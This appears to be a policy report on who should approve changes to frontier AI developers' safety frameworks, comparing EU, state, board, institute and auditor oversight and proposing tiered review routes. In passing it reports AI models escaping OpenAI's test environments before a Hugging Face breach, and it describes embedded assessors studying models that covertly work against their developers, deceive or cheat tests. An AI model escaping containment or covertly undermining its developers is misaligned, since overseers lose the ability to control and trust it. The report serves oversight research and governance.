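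The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and its updates only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive details. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code's safety chapter, has the same limits, with public summaries "as necessary". California requires companies to publish the full text, with redactions, but only for changes they consider material. A developer that follows both sets of rules must give the AI Office a record of every change and the public a justification for the material ones.

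The code also limits what a revision can change. In METR's template, a developer always analyses four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each danger it examines, it keeps at least one risk tier above what its models can already do. A signatory therefore cannot drop any of the four. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a tier for harmful manipulation, although its Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. However, the code does not specify how high the tiers must be, and METR warns that the sample safeguards in its template may not be enough.

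Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the highest fine for one violation in the American states.

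The Commission can use these powers against a weakened framework only indirectly, by arguing that the company no longer meets the act's requirements or that a model has become too dangerous. An American exchange regulator's silence can count as consent, but the Commission's does not, because it has no fixed period in which to object to an update. It may question a revision months later.

One EU provision comes closer to approval. If a company under scrutiny offers to reduce a risk, the European Commission can make the offer legally binding. The company could not then drop that safeguard by revising its framework, even if its own procedure allowed the change. The rest of the framework would remain as easy to change as before.

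The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little practice to judge. It does not have to announce requests for information, so a developer could be answering questions about a revision without the public knowing.

### Why lawmakers chose publication

The design was partly a political compromise. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, after critics called its requirements heavy-handed. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, earlier proposals would have included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, but SB 53 left both out. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois largely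 copied it.

The California Legislature said in its findings that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. On that view, a framework is mainly a source of information, and the state's job is to make sure the information is public and true. Requiring approval would change the state's role, because an official who approved a framework would share responsibility for it.

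Publication and notice let a developer that discovers a new danger tighten its rules the same day. That speed is a good reason not to require approval for every revision. But a law could require approval only for revisions that loosen a safeguard and keep most of this advantage, since tightenings could still take effect at once, as stronger warnings on American medicines do.

The legal limits are more serious. If three states each had a veto, developers would face the delays that drug companies already complain of, and one state could demand a change that another refused. Federal law may also override state rules, a possibility recognized in SB 53. A state that tried to stop a company from publishing a new statement of its own policy would probably face a free-speech challenge. A rule requiring the company to keep its old safeguards for a month after publication would be easier to defend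 because it would regulate conduct rather than speech.

The state regulators may also lack the expertise to approve framework changes. The agencies in charge in California and Illinois deal with emergencies, New York's new office belongs to a financial regulator, and none of them has a record of testing AI models. If they had to approve a new threshold for biological weapons, their staff might reject everything they didn't understand or approve whatever the company sent. The EU's AI Office is better placed, since supervising these models is its job. New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of running their laws, so they could in principle pay for specialists, but they would have to recruit them from better-paid jobs at the developers.

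The objections to approval do not justify letting a weakening take effect a month before anyone outside the company hears of it. Publishing a change before it takes effect would need no expert staff, and the states would not have to agree on whether the change was good. Critics, employees and other governments could respond before the company released a model under the new text. Under any of these four sets of rules, readers would still have found the ambiguity in Anthropic's research threshold only after the threshold took effect.

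## Boards, AI safety institutes and auditors: who could sign off

A law that required more than publishing revisions would have to name somebody who can refuse them. The candidates are the developer's board, a public body such as an AI safety institute, and an outside auditor. They differ in legal power to refuse, independence from the developer, access to unpublished information, technical competence, speed, and who is accountable for a wrong decision.

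### What a board committee can judge

Directors can block a revision without any new law because they already control the company. They can meet within days and are entitled to see its internal documents. They are also the right people to decide whether the company should accept a risk in exchange for revenue, since such decisions are a large part of their job. But few of them could tell whether a new biology test catches as many dangerous models as the old one. They depend on the staff who wrote the revision for questions like that.

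OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has the strongest documented powers of any such committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The most important one, as described by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. The committee can also require safety measures, up to halting a model's release.

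It has used these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of a board restraining management than Anthropic's changelog provides, although both formal requests concerned releases, not the text of a framework.

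The committee may already have a veto over revisions. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee has the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets that phrase. Deleting a safeguard from the Preparedness Framework seems to be such an action. The framework, which OpenAI wrote before the restructuring, leaves changes to the chief executive and does not mention the committee's right. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the relevant clause.

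But the group also found that the committee's members work part-time and that there is no public evidence they have staff of their own. As of September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had not yet appointed the second Foundation-only director it had promised by late October. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the Hugging Face breach. This matters because a right to see documents helps directors only if they know which ones to ask for.

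### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the sale raised $81 billion, the most on record. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News.

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they need a business reason for a costly safeguard. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. They may therefore refuse to loosen a safeguard even if refusing costs money, but they may also agree to loosen it, because Delaware law protects almost any balance struck by informed directors with no personal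 stake in the decision.

The listing makes it much easier to sue over that balance. In an unlisted company, shareholders need 2 percent of the shares to bring such a case, which would be $26 billion at a value of $1.3 trillion. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Investors can sue whether they think the board is too cautious or careless. They would probably lose, but directors now have a stronger reason to record why they approved a revision. Investors could also sue if the company described a weakening as "minor" and the share price fell after an accident.

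However, directors can now watch the share price react to a delay. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares, so their advice on revisions should matter more now that the company is listed. In one early sign of how the company behaves, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced eleven days after the debut that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. So the listing has not stopped management from choosing an expensive precaution, but it is not yet known whether the directors would refuse if management wanted to loosen the framework.

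### The committee in the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary, single-page document. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
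- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", a phrase that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but a revision can change what is intended. Suppose a company's framework requires two people to approve any copying of a model's files, and a revision reduces this to one. If one person approved every copy, the auditor finds that the control operated as intended and reports no problem to the committee.

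None of the four commitments covers this case. The companies could cover it themselves by requiring the committee to sign any revision that removes or weakens a control it oversees. The committee would already receive reports on how well the control had worked.

### Public bodies: no veto over the text

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test advanced models by agreement with the developers, and neither can compel a developer to submit a revision or keep an old version in force. In June, Trump ordered a scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, but Crowell & Moring describe it as voluntary too.

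Of the three, only the EU's AI Office is backed by binding law, but it cannot veto a change of wording either.

These bodies are more independent of a developer than any director is, but less independent of their governments. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. An American institute that objected to a weaker threshold might not get its own department's support. Developers can also put pressure on the British and American institutes by withdrawing voluntary access from a reviewer they find troublesome.

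Advisory review could still be valuable. A developer would send the institute any proposed revision that got a "yes" or "cannot tell" on any of the five screening questions. Within, say, ten working days, the institute would answer whether the new wording would miss any model that the old wording would have caught. The developer would then publish the institute's opinion with its own reply. An institute that has tested several companies' models is well placed to answer because it can try the new wording on real cases from each of them.

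Some European railway companies quietly ignored their assessors' unpublished opinions. If an AI safety institute published its opinion on a framework change, people could see whether the developer had responded. The developer could still advertise the review as government approval, so the opinion should state what the institute did not examine.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in September that outsiders who test only the finished model arrive too late. It pointed out that the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Safety frameworks consist largely of such procedures, so anyone judging a revision also needs to know how the company works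 day to day.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company:

| Assessor | What it will study |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
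| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

All four study models, tests or monitoring. None is responsible for judging changes to a framework, but their terms are the best available guide to what an outside signatory could expect to see.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on every request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and the agreement bars publishing any results about unreleased models. But Transluce will publish a list of what it requested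 and what OpenAI declined. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

Apollo has a team of six for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

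### What researchers objected to

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce writes that the access it received is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

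OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies, welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but concluded that they do not fulfill Altman's promise.

Some of the limits are reasonable, since a company worried about the security of its model files would be careless to let in outsiders without screening them. The most damaging limit for judging a revision is probably the approved list of employees, because the people who argued against the change may not be on it. An assessor would need a list of internal objections, like the one a futures exchange files, and the right to hear from any employee who wants to speak.

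Time is the other constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents. The team wrote in its own report that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six days might be enough to judge one paragraph of a framework if the assessor already knew the company's systems, but a new assessor would spend that time learning where the records are.

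### The auditor's client

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. The auditor knows this and may soften a finding without being asked. Illinois will ban fees that depend on the audit's result, which stops the most blatant form of the problem, but auditors will still hope to be rehired.

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, equipment and a place to work. It still depends on OpenAI, whose agreement it needs for the larger assessment it hopes to carry out in early 2027. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an assessment.

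Lawmakers and companies have proposed several remedies:

- **Registration.** California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report misconduct. This makes bad auditors easier to trace but does not test whether they are competent.
- **Designation.** SB 813, also introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage.
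- **Licensing.** Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or by third parties they license.
- **Waiting periods.** OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods" between working for an assessor and working for the developer.

SB 813's approach has a serious flaw for this purpose because, if a certificate protects developers in court, they will want the certifier most likely to grant one, and a person harmed after a wrong decision may have nobody to sue. By contrast, according to InfoCom, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules.

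Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. A stronger remedy would be for the regulator to assign each developer an auditor and pay the fees from a fund that all developers contribute to. But few organisations have the necessary skills. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and is now assessing OpenAI's training. If auditors faced long waiting periods and a ban on working for competitors, the regulator might soon have nobody left to assign.

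### Proposals to let regulators block models

In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic published a proposal for a model-testing law alongside the essay. Politico later obtained a subsequent, confidential draft bill that the company had discussed with congressional staff.

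According to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики*, the draft bill would require the Department of Commerce to ask a federal court to stop a model. The department could do so only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and the potential harm exceeded $1 billion or included more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Other agencies could not suspend a model on their own. Developers could pay their own evaluators, and there would be no common licensing standard. The draft would also limit the states' power to regulate.

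Critics called this weaker than the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, and said it could make dangerous models harder to block. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, said it did too little for public safety. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected that its low threshold for advanced models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. On 18 October, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws had been "insufficiently precise". He promised to revisit the risk thresholds and the approach to blocking, and to propose safeguards against developers choosing the most lenient auditor.

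The essay of 30 November seems partly to answer the critics. Amodei proposes five principles: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, limits on using new models to improve their successors, and a link between progress in ability and progress in safety. Under his plan, regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could set stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

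As reported, neither the draft bill nor the essay gives anyone a say over changes to a framework. The dispute with supporters of the Frontier Act has been about blocking models, the powers of the states and the independence of evaluators. The test of imminent harm would be particularly useless for reviewing changes to a framework. Deleting a safeguard for models that do not exist yet causes no imminent harm, so a court applying that test would have to let the deletion stand.

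Amodei's last principle could limit revisions indirectly, because it would bar a company from training or using a model that passes certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. If a statute or regulator sets those thresholds, a developer gains little by raising the ones in its framework. If the law instead refers to each developer's own thresholds, a developer could loosen its legal limits by revising its framework, so control over revisions would matter much more. Evaluators with employee-like access would help in either case, because they could read a draft while the company was still debating it.

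### Which signature for which finding

A revision that raises, narrows or blurs a capability threshold needs two approvals. The first should come from a body with the technical skill to establish which models the new wording would no longer cover, and an AI safety institute is the best candidate because it has seen models from several companies. The directors then have to accept responsibility for the result. If either refuses, the old threshold stays. Until a law gives an institute the power to block a revision, a developer could grant it in its own framework, or have an auditor sign with the institute's published opinion attached.

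Weakening a safeguard also calls for two signatures, one from an embedded assessor and one from the board. The assessor can check how many dangerous requests a filter stops, or how often a second approval has prevented a mistake. The board should sign because safeguards cost money, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may have asked for the change.

Most changes to tests need only a technical sign-off. An assessor can run the old and new versions on the same models and compare the results, so requiring directors to approve the change as well would delay it and add little.

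If a revision moves a decision from one executive to another, the board committee can judge whether the new person is independent enough. The committee should not be the only judge when the decision moves away from the board itself. An auditor who understands corporate controls could also sign off on that change, as could the Trust at Anthropic if it had a veto.

Directors are poorly placed to judge whether their company should disclose less, because publication may embarrass it. Whoever signs off needs access to the withheld material and must have nothing to lose from its release. An assessor can tell whether a passage would help a thief or only embarrass the company, but the developer must not be able to redact the assessor's answer.

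Two signatories may each assume that the other has done the work, so each should answer a separate question in writing. The technical reviewer should explain how the change affects the level of protection, and the board should explain why the company should accept the change. They can work at the same time, so the second signature need not add much delay.

| | Board committee | UK and US institutes | EU AI Office | Outside auditor or assessor |
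|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse a revision | Yes at Anthropic, where the full board votes; unclear at OpenAI | None | None over the text, though the Commission can restrict a model | None unless a framework or law grants it |
| Independence from the developer | Weak, stronger if members sit on no other company board | Strong, but open to political pressure and loss of access | Strong | Depends on who chooses and pays |
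| Unpublished information | Everything in principle, but mostly through management | What the developer agrees to share | Updated frameworks, and documents on demand | What the contract allows |
| Technical competence | Low without its own staff | High on models, lower on company governance | Supervises these models as its main job | High on models, mixed on governance |
| Speed | Days | No deadline; ten working days seems feasible for a narrow opinion | No deadline | Six weeks to four months in the pilots, less for one revision |
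| Who answers for a mistake | Named directors, to shareholders and the courts | Officials, to ministers or the president | The Commission, to the EU's parliament and courts | The firm, through its reputation and any licence |
| Findings it suits best | Accepting a weaker threshold or safeguard; decisions moved between executives | Thresholds | Thresholds; what outsiders can see | Safeguards; tests; what outsiders can see |

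## Setting the tiers: the cases compared and applied to actual revisions

The table compares how the systems described so far sort changes, who can refuse a change, and where each system has gone wrong or is likely to go wrong.

| System | What puts a change in the top tier | Who sorts it | Who approves | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | A "yes" to any of eight questions | The company | The regulator (NRC) | Old design stays | Inspectors missed flaws in San Onofre's screening |
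| US medicines | Substantial potential for harm, or a listed kind of change | The company; the regulator can move it up | The regulator (FDA) | Old version stays | Wyeth left a warning weak that it was free to strengthen |
| EU medicines | A possible significant impact on quality, safety or effectiveness | The company; the regulator has seven days to move it up | The regulator | Old version stays | Filings almost tripled in ten years |
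| US stock exchanges | Falling outside the categories that take effect on filing | The exchange | The SEC | New rule takes effect | An exchange filed a looser trading limit as "non-controversial" |
| US futures exchanges | A stay, for example because the rule is novel | The exchange; the CFTC can stay a rule | Nobody, unless the exchange asks | New rule takes effect | One undefined word decided the election contracts case |
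| European railways | The company's own judgement on six criteria | The company | Nobody; an assessor gives an opinion | Change goes ahead | Companies called almost everything "not significant" |
| Anthropic | Every change | No sorting | The board, after consulting the Trust | Old text stays | Detail moves to documents the board does not vote on |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A "material" update | Probably the legal department | Not stated | New text can take effect | Directors may see an update only afterwards |
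| California, New York, Illinois | A "material" modification | The developer | Nobody | New text is in force | "Material" has no definition |
| EU code of practice | Every update | No sorting | Nobody | New text is in force | The public may see only a summary |

In eight of the ten systems, the organisation making the change also classifies it, and this causes most of the problems. San Onofre's operator, the Boston Stock Exchange and many railway companies each classified their changes so that an available stricter review did not apply. Anthropic and the EU code avoid this by treating every revision alike, but they have other weaknesses. Anthropic has a reason to keep detail out of its policy, and the EU's AI Office receives every update but cannot refuse any.

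The systems also differ in what happens when a reviewer does nothing. The old version stays in place for nuclear plants, for the top tier of medicines and at Anthropic. In the other six systems, the change goes ahead. Only the drug rules consistently let a more cautious change take effect sooner than a less cautious one. The nuclear regulator asks to approve even a change that makes a design limit stricter, and the railway criteria don't depend on whether a change is more or less cautious.

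European drug regulators have the best check on how changes are sorted, because their seven-day review comes before a change takes effect. Nuclear inspectors usually check the sorting only after the change, and some railway authorities did not check it at all.

### How often frameworks get weaker unnoticed

Nobody has measured how often developers weaken a framework without telling readers. Two reviews come closest.

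In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. The median score was 20 percent on governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge a decision, audits and the board's role. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored lowest at 7 percent and Anthropic highest at 49 percent. A company could score 75 percent by copying the best existing provision on every governance criterion, so the low scores do not reflect a shortage of examples.

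The governance scores are approximate, because a few differ by up to four points between the study's table and its discussion. SaferAI, which ran the study, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

Only xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions during the assessment, and both lost points. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside testers would try to defeat its safeguards. By August its framework said only that xAI "may" give vetted testers unredacted versions of what it publishes. xAI also replaced a promise of immediate notice to law enforcement with "may notify". An earlier draft set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the August version no longer had them.

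Google DeepMind had listed four kinds of evidence it would use to monitor models after release, including attempted misuse and continued testing of safeguards. The new version mentioned only "post-market monitoring". It also let the company justify a release partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors. Stelling and colleagues report that neither company published a changelog or clear reasons with these edits. They add that a company may simplify its public text while improving what it does internally.

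Developers weakened both frameworks examined. These cases show that a developer can weaken a framework in several ways at once without pointing this out, and that a reader needs both versions to find the changes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often developers across the industry weaken their frameworks.

The second review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded it. The index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios used this finding as the headline of its article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

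The finding fits the four companies' published texts, but the judgements around it have less support than the coverage suggests. The summary says that "reviewers" think the retreat has undermined safety frameworks across the board, but the detailed chapter attributes this view to one reviewer and blames Anthropic's retreat in particular. The experts chose their own weights, and not all of them graded every subject. The institute is also not neutral about pausing, since its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff".

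WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said that the companies had "quietly" backed away. That is wrong for Anthropic, which announced its new policy and published long explanations. The index did not examine whether readers had noticed each change, so it is evidence that commitments weakened but gives little evidence about secrecy.

Zhu found that three quarters of the important changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which is consistent with both reviews. Loosening is common enough that a process should be designed for it. Someone would have to re-sort a random sample of the edits filed as minor to learn how often loosening goes unnoticed, a test that the railway evaluation also lacked.

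### A proposed route for each finding

The scheme proposed below combines the five screening questions with the parts of the other systems that seem to have worked best. No regulator or developer uses it.

| Answer to the screening questions | Route | Who signs or may object |
|---|---|---|
| A capability threshold is higher, narrower or vaguer | Prior approval | An AI safety institute and the board |
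| A safeguard is weaker or optional | Prior approval | An embedded assessor and the board |
| Testing or monitoring is less likely to find a danger | Prior approval, or notice under a plan agreed in advance | An embedded assessor |
| A decision moves to someone less independent | Prior approval | A board committee, joined by an auditor if the board itself loses the decision |
| Outsiders or staff see less | 30 days' notice | An assessor who can read the withheld material and halt the change |
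| "No" to all five, but the meaning changes | Publication with reasons on the day it takes effect | Nobody beforehand |
| "No" to all five, and the meaning stays the same | Changelog, with the five answers | Nobody beforehand |

Changes to what people can see have a lighter route because a developer can usually publish later what it wrongly withheld. The one exception should be a change that withholds information a reviewer would need to check a threshold or a safeguard. That change should wait for approval, because otherwise a developer could first hide the evidence against a revision and then make the revision.

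It would take a law to bind every developer to this scheme, but any developer could adopt it now by writing it into its own framework. California law would then require a large developer to follow that framework.

### Rules for difficult cases

"Cannot tell" should lead to a quick outside check. The developer sends the edit and its evidence to the person who would sign if the answer were "yes", and that person has seven days to answer "yes" or "no". If they don't answer in time, the answer defaults to "yes". This spares a developer with good evidence a long wait without rewarding vague writing.

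When a revision produces several findings, it takes effect on the schedule of the strictest route, and each signatory still answers their own question. For example, if a developer drops a test for hacking ability and also stops publishing its results, the assessor judges whether other tests would catch the same models and whether outsiders need the results. Both reviews can run at once, but the change cannot take effect until it is approved, even if the 30-day notice period ends first.

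Revisions that tighten the framework take effect immediately, and the developer publishes its reasons the same day. A revision that both tightens and loosens the framework still counts as a loosening, but if the two parts can stand alone, the developer can split them and apply the stricter part at once.

Emergencies sometimes call for a looser rule. During an epidemic, a biology filter might block laboratories developing a vaccine. American nuclear operators may depart from their licence when public safety requires it, and an AI safety framework could similarly let one named executive suspend a safeguard after writing down why. The executive would tell the board and the outside signatory within 24 hours, and the suspension would end after 14 days unless they ratified it. Nobody could use the exception to publish a model's files or delete records, because refusing to ratify those actions later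 could not undo them.

Each edit in a bundle gets its own five answers, so the harmless edits can go ahead while the others wait, unless they depend on each other. If the bundle were judged as a whole, a company could attach an urgent correction to a doubtful change and blame the reviewer for delaying both.

Because small changes can add up, the reviewer also compares each proposal with the last text that an outsider examined in full. For this, the reviewer uses the developer's list of everything it has filed as minor since then, which should include interpretations by staff. Once the combined effect would get a "yes", the latest edit goes to approval, however small it is, and the reviewer can question the earlier ones too.

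### Four revisions put through the scheme

Anthropic's version 2.2, which excluded more kinds of insider from a security standard, gets a "yes" on safeguards, so it would need signatures from an embedded assessor and the board. To test Anthropic's claim that few employees are able to steal a model, the assessor could count the people who could copy the model's files without help and check whether anyone would notice. The assessor might find the change justified if there were five such people, but might ask for a rule that two people must approve every copy if there were several hundred.

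Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released the first model it protected to that standard. With a 30-day review, the company would have had to file by 22 April 2025, postpone the release, or meet the stricter wording. This inconvenience is intended, because somebody else should look at a standard that changes just before a company first has to meet it.

Version 3.2 gets five "no" answers. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which moved those decisions towards people with less to lose from a critical result. Once its board had voted, the company could publish the revision with reasons and apply it the same day. A later revision that removed these powers would get a "yes" and need approval.

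Version 3.4 lowered the number of employees guaranteed an unredacted Risk Report to 200. Once the fifth question covers staff as well as outsiders, the answer for this change is "yes", so it gets 30 days' notice.

The assessor would mainly be concerned about who the 200 readers are, because the policy does not specify how the company picks them. If most of them helped write the report, few would be likely to object to it. Their objections can help prompt the outside review that Anthropic must obtain for a heavily redacted report on its most capable models. An assessor could reasonably allow the change on condition that some of the 200 come from teams that had no part in the report.

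The same release corrected typing errors and formatting. Those edits belong in the changelog, but they still need the five answers. Anthropic's policy italicizes "highly capable" when it means a model past the policy's threshold for automated AI research, as a footnote explains. If an editor removed the italics to tidy the page, readers could no longer be sure when the company's promise to delay development applied. Checking for this takes a minute if somebody has to write down the answer.

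### When approval is worth the wait

A simple calculation shows when prior approval is better than notice. Let *p* be the chance that a revision is harmful and *H* the average harm if a harmful one goes through. Approval stops a share *rₐ* of harmful revisions, and notice stops a smaller share *rₙ*. The delays cost *Dₐ* and *Dₙ*. The expected loss under each route is the harm that gets through plus the cost of waiting:

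*approval: p × H × (1 − rₐ) + Dₐ*

*notice: p × H × (1 − rₙ) + Dₙ*

Approval has the lower expected loss when

*p × H × (rₐ − rₙ) > Dₐ − Dₙ*

Suppose one in ten revisions of a certain kind is harmful, and approval stops 80 percent of those while notice stops 30 percent. The left side is then 0.1 × *H* × 0.5, or 0.05 × *H*, so approval is worth it if the harm is more than 20 times the extra cost of delay. If waiting for approval costs a developer $2 million more than giving notice, the average harm from a harmful revision has to exceed $40 million.

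*H* is an average over all harmful revisions of that kind, most of which will never lead to a disaster. Suppose one in a thousand does. If the disaster costs $1 billion, *H* is $1 million, and approval is worthwhile only if the extra delay costs less than $50,000. If it costs $100 billion, the limit rises to $5 million. OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm at roughly these two scales, so the choice of definition could by itself determine whether approval is worthwhile.

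The formula also shows why changes at the bottom of the proposed scheme don't need approval. If only one formatting edit in 10,000 is harmful, and the shares stopped are the same as before, approval is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds 20,000 times the loss from delay. Requiring approval for such edits would waste everyone's time. Approval is an even worse choice for a tightening, because the loss from delay includes the danger that continues while the stricter rule waits.

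The result depends heavily on the gap between *rₐ* and *rₙ*. A board that agrees to nearly everything might stop 35 percent of harmful revisions instead of 80. Its advantage over notice would then be 5 points instead of 50, and approval would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded 200 times the delay cost. The case for approval also weakens if the people receiving notices read them properly and act in time. If they stopped 70 percent of harmful revisions, the harm would have to exceed 100 times the delay cost to justify approval. A regulator with a little money to spend might therefore do more good by hiring people to read notices than by requiring more approvals.

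None of these probabilities comes from data, and a developer and a regulator would probably choose very different ones. But with the formula, they would be disagreeing about a particular number. If the developer thinks *p* is 0.01 and the regulator thinks it is 0.2, they can check both estimates against past revisions of the same kind.

### How many reviews a team can handle

In another example with invented numbers, a developer makes 40 edits a year, four of them important. One outside team takes 30 days for each full review and does one at a time.

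The changelog entries for Anthropic's versions 3.1 to 3.4 list 14 separate changes, not counting corrections of style and spelling, and those versions came out within 134 days of version 3.0. At that pace, the company would make about 38 changes a year, so forty is plausible.

If the screening questions catch 90 percent of the important edits and wrongly flag 10 percent of the 36 harmless ones, the team receives 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2 edits, which take 216 days a year. Reading the answers more cautiously might catch 97.5 percent but flag 25 percent of the harmless ones. The team then receives 3.9 + 9 = 12.9 edits, which take 387 days. The queue would grow by 22 days of work every year, and the developer would wait longer each time.

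The stricter setting catches an extra 0.3 important edits a year, or about one every three years, but requires 5.7 more reviews every year. The extra reviews could be worthwhile if the edit they catch would have removed the only test for biological weapons, but one team cannot do them all without changing the process.

One remedy is a short first review, in which the team might, for example, spend three days on each flagged edit and clear two thirds of the harmless ones. The other is to add a second team.

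| Arrangement | Important edits caught, out of 4 | Full reviews a year | Days of work per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser screening, one team | 3.6 | 7.2 | 216 |
| Cautious screening, one team | 3.9 | 12.9 | 387 |
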